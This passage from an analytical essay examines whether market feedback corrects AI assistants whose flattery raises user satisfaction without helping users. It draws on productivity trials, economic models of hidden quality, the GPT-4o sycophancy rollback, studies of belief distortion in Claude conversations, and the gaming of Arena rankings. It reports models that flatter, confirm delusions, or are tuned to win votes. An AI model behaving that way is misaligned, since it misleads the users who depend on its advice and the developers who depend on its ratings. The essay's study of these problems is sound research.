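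The experiment doesn't show that training on approval caused the model's behaviour. Batista and Griffiths mention other possible causes, such as the model treating a stated guess as a request for supporting examples. Praise wasn't the main problem, since 11.8% of a fifth group found the rule with an assistant told to be enthusiastic about their thinking. The puzzle was also artificial, took about five minutes and had little at stake.

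Even so, the result weakens the idea that users will learn from accumulating evidence, because more evidence can make them worse judges when the assistant supplies it. Checking facts would not help, because every series did fit the rule. In the original puzzle, people could test their own series, but here they depended on the assistant's examples. People may also dislike the feedback that teaches them most. About 16% of those who saw random series gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose series fitted their guess.

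### Misjudging help when nobody is persuading

Users can misjudge how much an assistant helps them even when nobody is trying to influence their opinion. The best-known example is a trial by METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

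The programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Their estimate moved only 4 of the 43 points needed to match the measured figure. The measured effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer, but even if tasks took only 2% longer, the programmers' later estimate was wrong by 22 points.

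The programmers were experts in their own projects, and most tasks took only a couple of hours. They had also recorded the times that the researchers used to calculate the slowdown. But each programmer completed only about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and tasks vary greatly in length. If everyone's times were equally noisy, the confidence interval for a single programmer would be about four times as wide as the interval for all 16, or about 70 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect a 19% slowdown. The programmers could have noticed that they didn't know whether AI was helping, but not that it was slowing them down.

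The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. The true savings are probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks from the trial to avoid doing them without it.

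Objective measurements also show that better models help people more. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants tried to speed up the same piece of software. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This suggests that the time people need to do this kind of work with AI is falling quickly.

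The misjudgment may have lasted longer than the slowdown. METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates a more robust finding than the slowdown. If AI now saves about a fifth of the time on these tasks, a programmer who has always estimated 20% is now correct, even if their judgment hasn't improved. The gap between reports and reality can therefore close because the tool improves, and a company could wrongly conclude that its users had become better judges.

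In surveys by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Since the tools improved over that year, the fall could mean that developers had started to correct their earlier enthusiasm. It could also mean that different people answered, or that developers were judging AI's help against higher expectations.

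People may learn more from published measurements than from their own experience. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. On questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR leans toward thinking that its staff adjusted their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, though AI may also help less with the kind of work they do.

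### When users can learn

These results suggest that users learn how good an assistant is when feedback comes quickly, they have something to compare the assistant with, and they can tell that the result came from its advice. The last condition is the hardest to meet, and meeting the first two doesn't guarantee it. In METR's trial, programmers finished tasks within hours and did some with AI and some without, but no single programmer could separate the effect of the tools from the difficulty of the task.

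Code can meet all three conditions if users are judging whether it works rather than whether it saved them time. A user runs a program, sees it fail and knows which assistant wrote it. Personal advice usually meets none of them. The bookkeeper waits six months for the outcome, never learns what would have happened if she had stayed, and can blame her new manager if things go badly. This makes her assistant's advice close to a credence good.

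A rough calculation shows how much the size and clarity of the effect matter. Suppose that good advice works out 60% of the time and flattering advice 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual 5% threshold, someone would need to follow about

7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

pieces of each kind. Nobody makes that many decisions about jobs. If good advice worked 95% of the time and bad advice 50%, about a dozen of each would be enough. Users can therefore learn to avoid an assistant whose code often fails or whose advice is disastrous, but not one that makes their decisions slightly worse.

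Using an assistant can also leave people with nothing to compare it to. The programmers who would no longer work without AI gave up their best way of finding out how much it helped. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 592 people, those who discussed a problem with a sycophantic assistant were more likely to feel they had talked it through enough than those who used a neutral one. They also expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand. Both effects were small, but they make the bookkeeper less likely to hear from someone who disagrees.

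Greater capability could improve some of these conditions, since an assistant could keep a record of its advice, ask how things turned out and remind the user what it had predicted. But it could also make them worse. Becker and colleagues found that programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken, which made the benefit of a more capable tool harder to measure. None of these trials varied capability while holding training fixed, so they can't show which effect is larger. They do suggest that a few weeks of use is not enough to remove the ratings advantage an assistant gains by agreeing with people.

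## What economics and earlier services show about market correction

A market can make hollow satisfaction costly to produce even if most users never notice it. Few drivers could judge whether their brakes are well designed, but carmakers have strong reasons to design them well because testers, insurers or courts would probably expose bad ones. If assistants were like cars in this respect, the detection rate δ in the cost model could be high even though the typical user detects nothing.

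### How a few informed buyers can protect the rest

Suppose a company makes its assistant more flattering and its ratings rise. Buyers can force the company to undo the change only if several things happen in turn.

1. Someone discovers the fault. They need an outcome they can measure and something to compare it with. A reviewer who tries an assistant for an afternoon has both for code, but neither for career advice.
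2. Buyers hear about the fault and believe it. The source needs enough money to keep testing and no stake in the result. Users' own reviews are a poor substitute if most users make the same mistake.
3. Informed buyers leave. They need a better alternative that they can recognize as better, and moving to it must not be too much trouble.
4. The company loses more from the buyers who leave than it gains from those who stay.
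5. The company removes the fault instead of hiding it better, which depends on how hard the test is to game.

A small minority can be enough for the fourth step. Suppose a company has 100 customers who each bring in $20 a month, and it makes its assistant more flattering. The 90 who don't notice spend an extra $1 each, but the other ten notice and five of them cancel. The company gains $90 and loses $100, so it has a reason to reverse the change. If it does, the 90 benefit without learning about the problem.

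This protection depends on everyone getting the same product. If the assistant flatters only the customers who won't object, the company keeps all 100 customers and the extra $90. Carmakers can't fit worse brakes for careless buyers, but a model trained on simulated users' ratings learned to distinguish between users in this way.

Rivals can also discover a fault and advertise it, if that wins them customers. Reputation matters if buyers connect the harm with the company and the company wants their future business. Liability can work even if nobody switches, because a single injured user can sue. But she usually has to show that the advice caused a loss, and the bookkeeper could hardly prove that she would have been better off in her old job.

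### What users can and can't judge

In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can check before they buy, such as the style of a dress, from those they discover by using the product, such as the taste of canned tuna. Economists call a product a search good if the first kind matters most and an experience good if the second does. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). In one of their examples, a patient whose appendix is removed may recover well whether or not it was diseased, so recovery doesn't show that the operation was necessary.

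Most uses of an assistant combine these qualities.

| Use | What the user can judge | What is hard to judge | Likely correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Wording, before sending it (search) | Whether another letter would have worked better (credence) | Quick for wording |
| Code | Whether it runs, within minutes (experience) | Hidden security flaws (credence without an expert) | Quick for failures, slower for hidden flaws |
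| Recipe | Taste, the same evening (experience) | Long-term effects on health (credence) | Quick for taste |
| Career advice | Clarity and tone, at once (experience) | Whether another choice would have been better (credence) | Slow |
| Emotional support | Relief, at once (experience) | Whether she copes better months later (mostly credence) | Slow |

A market can therefore improve one quality of an assistant without improving another. The bookkeeper can compare two resignation letters and choose the assistant that writes the better one, but she has no similar way to compare advice about whether to resign. A well-written letter may even make her trust the advice more, though the advice may be no better.

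More capable models could widen this difference if, as Wang and Huang assume, their work is harder to evaluate. For example, a user can see whether an accounting system runs but can't check every part of it.

### When exposing a fault does not pay

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why an honest rival will not necessarily expose a flattering assistant, even when there are many competitors and advertising is free.

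Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel room that costs $100 to provide. Guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and warns everyone about the other hotel's charges. Guests who hear the warning can avoid the extras, for instance by bringing a mobile phone, but the inconvenience is as bad for them as paying $10. They still choose the first hotel, because $80 plus that inconvenience is equivalent to $90, which is less than Transparent's $100. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", because Transparent's warning helps its competitor's customers without winning any of them over.

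The result depends on the share of guests who are unaware, α. The room costs 100 − 20α dollars, and an aware guest who avoids the extras has a total cost of 110 − 20α dollars.

| Unaware guests | Room price | Total for an aware guest | Transparent's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $90 | $100 |
| 80% | $84 | $94 | $100 |
| 50% | $90 | $100 | $100 |
| 40% | $92 | $102 | $100 |

Hotels can keep hiding the charges when the share of guests who are unaware of them exceeds the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, here $10/$20, or one half. Below that share, aware guests would prefer Transparent. Hotels then advertise their extras and cut the price of those extras to $10, so guests no longer bother to avoid them.

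The same logic could apply to assistants. Suppose an honest assistant costs $20 a month, and flattery earns a company an extra $8 a month from each user who doesn't notice it, because those users stay longer. If 80% don't notice, competition can push the flattering assistant's price down by $6.40, to $13.60. A user who learns about the flattery might keep the cheaper assistant, ask it for criticism and check important advice elsewhere. If she would pay $4 a month to avoid that trouble, the flattering assistant effectively costs her $17.60 and she stays, but if she would pay $7, it costs her $20.60 and she switches to the honest one. The easier it is for informed users to protect themselves, the less pressure they put on the company to protect everyone else.

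But hotel charges move money from guests to hotels, and competition returns it to guests as cheaper rooms. Bad advice can cost a user thousands of dollars while earning the company very little, so an honest rival has much more to offer anyone who understands the difference. However, any company can advertise its assistant as honest, and users can't check that claim as easily as guests can check whether Transparent's parking is free.

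#### What ends the hiding

Learning can make hidden charges unprofitable. Gabaix and Laibson extend the model to customers who face a charge repeatedly after choosing a company, as with bank account fees. If avoiding a fee costs half as much as paying it, and each customer faces it ten times, their condition for hiding the fee holds only if unaware customers pay it more than five times before learning to avoid it. They cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they have an account. However, new customers keep arriving, experienced ones forget, and banks invent new fees. If users are slow to recognize an assistant's flattery, there is less need for new forms of it.

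Independent information also helps. In an experiment that Gabaix and Laibson describe, business students avoided high-fee funds only when the researchers pointed out the fees. Magazines such as *Consumer Reports* can do this for many products, but non-profit testers may lack money, and commercial ones may have reasons to mislead. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend changing investments often, which gives readers a reason to keep buying the magazine.

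Governments can require disclosure, which is simplest when a single number can describe the problem. A printer's label could state the cost of ink per page, but Gabaix and Laibson point out that no such number exists for a bank account's many fees. Flattery is even harder to put on a label, because the same assistant may be blunt about a user's code but flattering about their career.

### Teachers whose students did worse later

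Universities have relied on satisfaction ratings for decades, and the US Air Force Academy has unusually good records of how its students did afterwards. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used data on 10,534 students at the Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses. All introductory calculus students follow the same syllabus and sit the same exams, which professors mark jointly so that a lenient professor can't inflate their own students' scores. Students must then take further courses in mathematics and engineering, even if they plan to study humanities.

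Professors whose students scored higher in calculus also got better evaluations, with a rank correlation of 0.36, but those whose students did better in the later courses got worse evaluations, with a correlation of −0.31. The professor who ranked last on later results ranked sixth on evaluations. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have taught more closely to the exam, which all professors could see in advance, while more experienced ones taught a broader understanding.

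A professor one standard deviation better on either measure raised students' scores by only about 0.05 standard deviations, so the rank of any one professor is uncertain. The evaluations reflected a real benefit in the first course, but they didn't reward the benefit that came later, and students had little chance to correct this. Each student normally takes introductory calculus once, with one professor, and evaluates the course before the later ones begin. Researchers needed random assignment and records linking thousands of students' results across courses to see the pattern.

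### The dispute over satisfied patients

The best-known warning from medicine is much less certain. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) analysed a survey of 51,946 American adults who had rated their health care and how well their doctors listened and explained things. The most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on health care the following year than the least satisfied quarter and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. Among the 36,428 people whose survival the researchers could track, for 3.9 years on average, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied. The estimates adjusted for age, income, illness and earlier use of health care.

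One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments, some of which harm them. Fenton and colleagues cite a study in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain. But their own study didn't assign patients to doctors at random, and the middle two quarters of patients by satisfaction had almost the same mortality as the least satisfied quarter. *Satisfied to Death* (2012), a letter by Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, proposes methodological reasons for the mortality result.

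Sicker patients may also get more attention from their doctors and appreciate it more. In the same survey data, the link between satisfaction and mortality was statistically significant for deaths that medical care could not have prevented, but not for those it could have. We would expect the opposite if indulgent doctors were causing the deaths.

Some of the original team returned to the question with more data in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), which studied 92,952 people, of whom 907 died within the two years of the survey. Satisfaction had no link with mortality when they adjusted only for characteristics such as age and income. Once they also adjusted for how people rated their own health, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying, though the link appeared only among women.

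This pattern could arise if people who rate their doctors generously also rate their own health generously. A satisfied patient who reports good health would then tend to be sicker than a dissatisfied patient who gives the same answer, so adjusting for self-rated health would make satisfaction look harmful. Studies of assistants could be biased in the same way if they adjusted for how users rated their lives instead of assigning assistants at random.

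*Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* (Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues, 2021) tested the suspected mechanism more directly. It measured how much unnecessary care the patients of 100,743 doctors and other primary care clinicians received, then compared this with ratings from a mostly separate sample of the same clinicians' patients, so that a patient's own illness or outlook could not easily create a link between the two. Providing more unnecessary care apparently doesn't earn clinicians better ratings. When clinicians were divided into tenths by the amount of unnecessary care their patients received, average ratings differed between groups by at most 0.06 points out of 10. The exception was waiting times, which patients rated worse where there was more unnecessary care.

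Other research suggests that patients' opinions are informative about the quality of their care. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites a review of 55 studies, 77% of which linked better patient experience with safer or more effective care. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*. Most of this evidence is also observational, but it gives little support to the idea that satisfaction and health generally move in opposite directions.

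Patient surveys may work reasonably well because they ask about things patients can observe, such as whether the doctor explained the treatment clearly. Nurses, pharmacists and other doctors can notice some errors that patients miss. People who use an AI assistant rarely have anyone else checking its advice.

### Social media users who would rather be without it

Informed customers don't always leave. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Beforehand, the median participant wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for that long, suggesting that people valued it highly. Yet those who deactivated gained about an hour a day and reported slightly higher wellbeing, by 0.09 standard deviations, though they knew less about the news.

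After a few weeks without Facebook, participants used it less than the control group and put a lower value on it. The break let them compare life with and without Facebook, which ordinary use doesn't, but the researchers had to pay them to take it. The estimated effect on wellbeing was small and based on self-reports from people who knew they had left Facebook. Still, the study shows that what people would pay for a service can be a poor guide to how much better off it makes them.

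Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a different reason why people keep using a product. They asked American college students how much they would accept or pay to deactivate TikTok or Instagram, with real money at stake. According to early results, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok if everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

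Many of these students wanted access to TikTok mainly because being the only one without it was worse. The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026) calls this a "product market trap". A company that looked only at individual demand would wrongly conclude that the students were better off with TikTok. They knew what they disliked, so the trap didn't require anything to shift their judgment, but none of them could remove the platform from everyone else's life.

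Assistants create less of this pressure because people mostly use them alone. The bookkeeper doesn't lose touch with her friends if she stops using one. She might still feel that she needs an assistant because other job applicants have one, and she might keep using it to write letters after she stops trusting its advice. The company could then learn little from her continued use about whether the advice was good.

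### Where correction worked

Warranties make sellers pay for faults that buyers discover only later. If one washing machine in 50 breaks during the warranty and a repair costs $300, the warranty costs the maker $6 per machine. If one in five breaks, it costs $60. A maker of unreliable machines can't afford to offer the same terms at the same price, so buyers can use the warranty to judge reliability before anything breaks. This works because both sides can agree that a machine has broken. A company could similarly guarantee that its assistant's code will pass agreed tests, but it couldn't guarantee that a new job will make someone happier.

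Independent testing can reveal faults that buyers would otherwise discover too late. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, began testing cars by crashing the front corner on the driver's side into a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars earned a "good" or "acceptable" rating. Carmakers improved their designs, but when the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs in 2016, only one performed well enough for a "good" rating, although all seven had earned one on the driver's side. The tests had exposed one fault and given carmakers a reason to fix it, but some had fixed little else. Similarly, a public test of flattery in career advice could lead AI developers to reduce it there but not in relationship advice.

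Under professional licensing, other professionals assess advisers whose advice clients can't judge themselves. A patient may not know whether an operation was necessary, but another surgeon can often tell from the records. Economists disagree about how much licensing improves quality, since it also limits competition. Experts could review an assistant's conversations in the same way, but like paid annotators, they wouldn't see how the advice turned out.

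Medicines are probably the closest precedent for personal advice, because patients often recover or decline for reasons unrelated to a drug. Until 1962, US law required makers to show that new drugs were safe, but not that they worked. The government then had experts review the evidence for drugs approved since 1938. By 1984, it had dealt with about 3,400 products and judged about 1,050 of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed these drugs, in some cases for decades, without the market removing them. Controlled trials showed which drugs worked, and the new law gave companies a reason to run them.

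Trials could also detect hollow satisfaction that users themselves miss. But a drug's formula stays the same for years, while companies replace their AI models every few months, so a six-month trial may end after the company has withdrawn the version it tested.

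## The record of deployed assistants

No general-purpose assistant has had to pass a controlled trial before release. Evidence about assistants in everyday use comes mainly from companies' accounts of their own mistakes, studies of real conversations, and public rankings of models. The best-documented mistake is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model.

### An update that passed its tests

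OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users posted examples online. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

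In that first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, fuller account, it described several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and updates to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

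A made-up example shows how harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's total reward by 1 point, and each of three changes raises the reward for flattery by 0.4 points. With one change, flattery still lowers the total by 0.6 points, and with two, by 0.2. With all three, it raises the total by 0.2, so training starts to make flattery more common. Developers who tested the changes one at a time would see no problem.

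OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone than about flattery. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that the whole process covered hundreds of signals. OpenAI released the model because it gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

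The episode supports the counterargument about detection in one respect, because complaints led the company to reverse its decision within days, even though its own metrics had supported it. The public may have noticed what the A/B test missed because people could compare replies and see the model praise obviously terrible plans. In the cost model, users raised the detection rate δ by pooling what they had seen.

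Pooling works best when a model treats everyone alike and the flattery looks absurd in a screenshot. But a reply that encouraged the bookkeeper to resign without mentioning her savings would look sensible. Over the previous year, OpenAI had released several other major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, also without testing for sycophancy, and nobody knows whether any of them shifted users' judgment less noticeably. The episode is also weak evidence about the effect of capability, because OpenAI blamed a change in training, not a larger or more capable model.

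OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results were good. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that in the same month the company had removed mass manipulation from the risks its safety framework covers before release.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The company said that on prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. Many users asked for the old model back, and some described it as a friend they had lost. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and soon made GPT-5 warmer.

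Users protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people, and users who didn't pay couldn't choose it.

They missed the ordinary GPT-4o, which many of them had used for over a year, rather than the April version, which had lasted only a few days. Their long experience with the model is a reason to take their judgment seriously, as is the fact that they had tried its replacement. But they were comparing a familiar tool with one they had used for a few days, and the switch had disrupted their routines without warning. People might protest like this because GPT-4o had really helped them, because they only thought it had, or because they had grown attached to it. Some simple tests could help distinguish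 these explanations.

| Test | If GPT-4o really helped | If the satisfaction was hollow | If users were attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model from randomly chosen users and track their wellbeing | Falls and stays lower | Little lasting change | Falls, then recovers |
| Have users compare unlabelled replies from both models | They prefer GPT-4o's, and later outcomes support them | They prefer GPT-4o's, but outcomes don't support them | Their preference weakens without the label |
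| Ask users to rate GPT-4o's old advice again once they know the result | Ratings hold up | Ratings fall | No clear prediction |

The explanations can overlap, because people also get attached to things that are good for them. Grief over a lost friend doesn't mean the friendship was harmful. But in the British trial of warm and cold models, attachment grew without any measurable benefit to health, so strong feelings about a model are weak evidence that it helped.

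OpenAI could have run the first test by retiring GPT-4o a few months early for a random half of its subscribers, much as the Facebook researchers paid a random group to leave. The restoration in August created two groups, since only paying users regained the model, but paying users probably differ from the rest in how much they use an assistant and what for.

The protesters may also have been unusual. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a public preference ranking, adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, in which the chat version of GPT-5 came first that September. A model can please the average voter and still disappoint a minority who wanted something else. We can't tell from an average whether that minority lost real help or a source of flattery.

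### Conversations that users rated highly

Protests show only what the most vocal users think. Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use in a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models read the conversations so that the researchers did not have to see users' messages. The models graded each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives the rates for severe cases in its summary of the study.

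| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically hands moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. This fits the prediction that judgment-shifting would appear first in personal advice, where users are least able to check what they're told, but it doesn't show that capability makes judgment-shifting worse.

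Claude rarely made things up in these conversations. It most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, and next most often by making precise claims about things nobody could know. Users mostly invited this by asking whether they were wrong, what a partner really felt or what to write, and they seldom pushed back on the answer.

In the separate sample of rated conversations, ratings were above average where there was potential for distortion, but well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values. Each conversation has only one rating, so this comparison is between different users and can't show whether users lowered their ratings once they had seen the results of their actions.

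The classifier also found many of the low-rated cases through expressions of regret, such as "you made me do stupid things". Someone who writes that is unlikely to press thumbs-up, so the low ratings partly result from how the group was defined. The group would not include users who followed bad advice and remained content, or who never came back to complain. The above-average ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs are more informative, because that group was not defined by whether users were pleased.

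The study's categories don't match hollow satisfaction exactly. In one of the researchers' invented examples, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the assistant to decide what to do next. One answer tells the user to stop working and eat. The other gives the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. Anthropic's reward model scored the first answer at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. Under the standard formula for reward models, these scores predict that people would prefer the first answer 73% of the time. The researchers' grader marked that answer as disempowering, but it does what the user asked and may well have been the more helpful of the two.

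Rare events are also hard to count. More than 95% of the classifier's grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases it reported. Sharma and colleagues therefore present their rates as a broad picture, not precise estimates.

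### Preference rankings as a market signal

A public ranking could push companies to make better assistants even if individual users never compare them. The best-known ranking is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two unnamed models, usually within minutes of entering a prompt. Their votes are a form of reported satisfaction. A high rank brings attention and customers, which gives developers a reason to train models to win votes.

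In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Arena. Arena's operators then said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human voters. They released more than 2,000 of its head-to-head results and added the version that the public could download. That version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, which quotes a user's post placing it 32nd.

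The ranking already had a partial defence against this kind of tailoring. Style control adds a term to the formula that turns votes into scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) + β(*x*(A) − *x*(B))])

Here *x* is a feature such as an answer's length, β is how strongly voters favour that feature, and *r* is the score that remains after the formula accounts for it. The Decoder reports that the experimental Llama 4 fell from second place to fifth with style control on. Length and formatting therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions. The rest could be due to tone, better answers or some other feature that voters liked and the formula left out.

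In an analysis of emotional style, Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a 100-point Elo lead. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. When the analysts controlled for tone and emojis as well as formatting, the experimental Llama 4 and Grok 3 dropped, while Claude 3.7 rose. They caution that cheerful answers may also be better in ways they did not measure.

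In an earlier analysis, Arena adjusted its ranking for length and style, and two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models. An attractive style had apparently let them compete with much stronger models, which fits the suggestion that pleasing people takes little capability.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked, which gave them another way to gain places. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. This is best-of-n selection again, applied to whole models. If all 27 were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differed in their appeal to voters, the company would also be selecting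 for that appeal, whatever its source.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data from none to 70%, the model's win rate on a test drawn from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as the model fitting the ranking rather than improving in general, though training on real users' questions might also help real users. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking and felt that Arena had shown its models to too few voters.

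Small differences between top-ranked models deserve little weight. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first.

#### Changes to the rankings since 2025

Arena has revised its methods many times since. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the company has labelled the score of a model tested anonymously "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. The company now discards votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. In May 2026 it began correcting for two further biases in some votes, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the same company as the earlier replies in a conversation.

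A bigger change is that some of Arena's rankings no longer depend mainly on votes. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026 for models that carry out tasks, also uses signs such as whether people download the resulting file, try again or express disapproval. The Alignment Index, which followed in October, counts failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task. Appealing wording does little to make a broken file usable, so it should be harder to raise scores on these measures through judgment-shifting.

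They have also had to be revised. Until September, the score for responding well to correction gave models credit for fixing mistakes after a user complained, but not for getting things right the first time. Arena noticed that this hid an advantage of the newest models, which need fewer corrections, and changed the score. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theoretical remedy, in which people keep revising an incomplete objective. It worked here because the fault was visible in the session records, but those records would not show whether the bookkeeper was right to resign.

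### Whether newer models flatter less

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests show sycophancy declining over much the same period in which their models became far more capable. Anthropic states that it has fallen across generations of Claude, though it hasn't disappeared, and OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 show a fall of more than half. If capability widened the gap on its own, we might expect sycophancy to have got worse with each generation.

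Other trends are less encouraging. Kirk and colleagues measured 100 models and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was increasing. The share of rated Claude conversations with potential for distortion also rose, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues note that this increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over months, so new models can't be the whole explanation. Signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs or acted against their values also rose in the summer, then fell at the end of the period.

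Sycophancy can fall in tests while risk rises in use, because tests typically repeat the same situations while users change what they ask about. Suppose a new model flatters users in 6% of personal conversations, down from 10%, but personal conversations grow from 5% to 10% of the total. Personal conversations with flattery then rise from 0.5% to 0.6% of the total, even though the model has improved. A shift between topics can't explain all of Anthropic's upward trend, which also appears within the riskiest topics. But within those topics, users may also have raised more serious problems or become more willing to describe them.

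The fall in measured sycophancy is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that better models inevitably please people in ways that hurt them. It is weaker evidence about what greater capability does when the training signal stays the same, because developers were deliberately training against sycophancy as their models improved. The trend does show that greater capability has not prevented developers from reducing the kind of flattery they test for.

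Those tests could miss subtler ways of shifting users' judgment. They typically check whether a model praises poor work or abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The assistant in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle did neither, but its accurate examples made people more confident in wrong rules. Williams and colleagues' models encouraged harm in a susceptible 2% of users, yet scored no worse on public sycophancy tests. If training still rewards approval but penalizes open flattery, the cost model predicts that some of the effort will shift to kinds of influence the penalty doesn't cover, so test scores would improve faster than users' lives.

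How much this matters depends on what developers optimize now. After the April update, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help where users learn how things turned out, as they do when code breaks a week later. But users still report long-term satisfaction themselves, and it helps less with personal advice, where they rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Sharma and colleagues describe a wider shift toward training on written principles, with human feedback still central. They suggest rewarding models for users' long-term outcomes, which would come closer to real satisfaction if developers could collect enough data on those outcomes.

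### What the record leaves out

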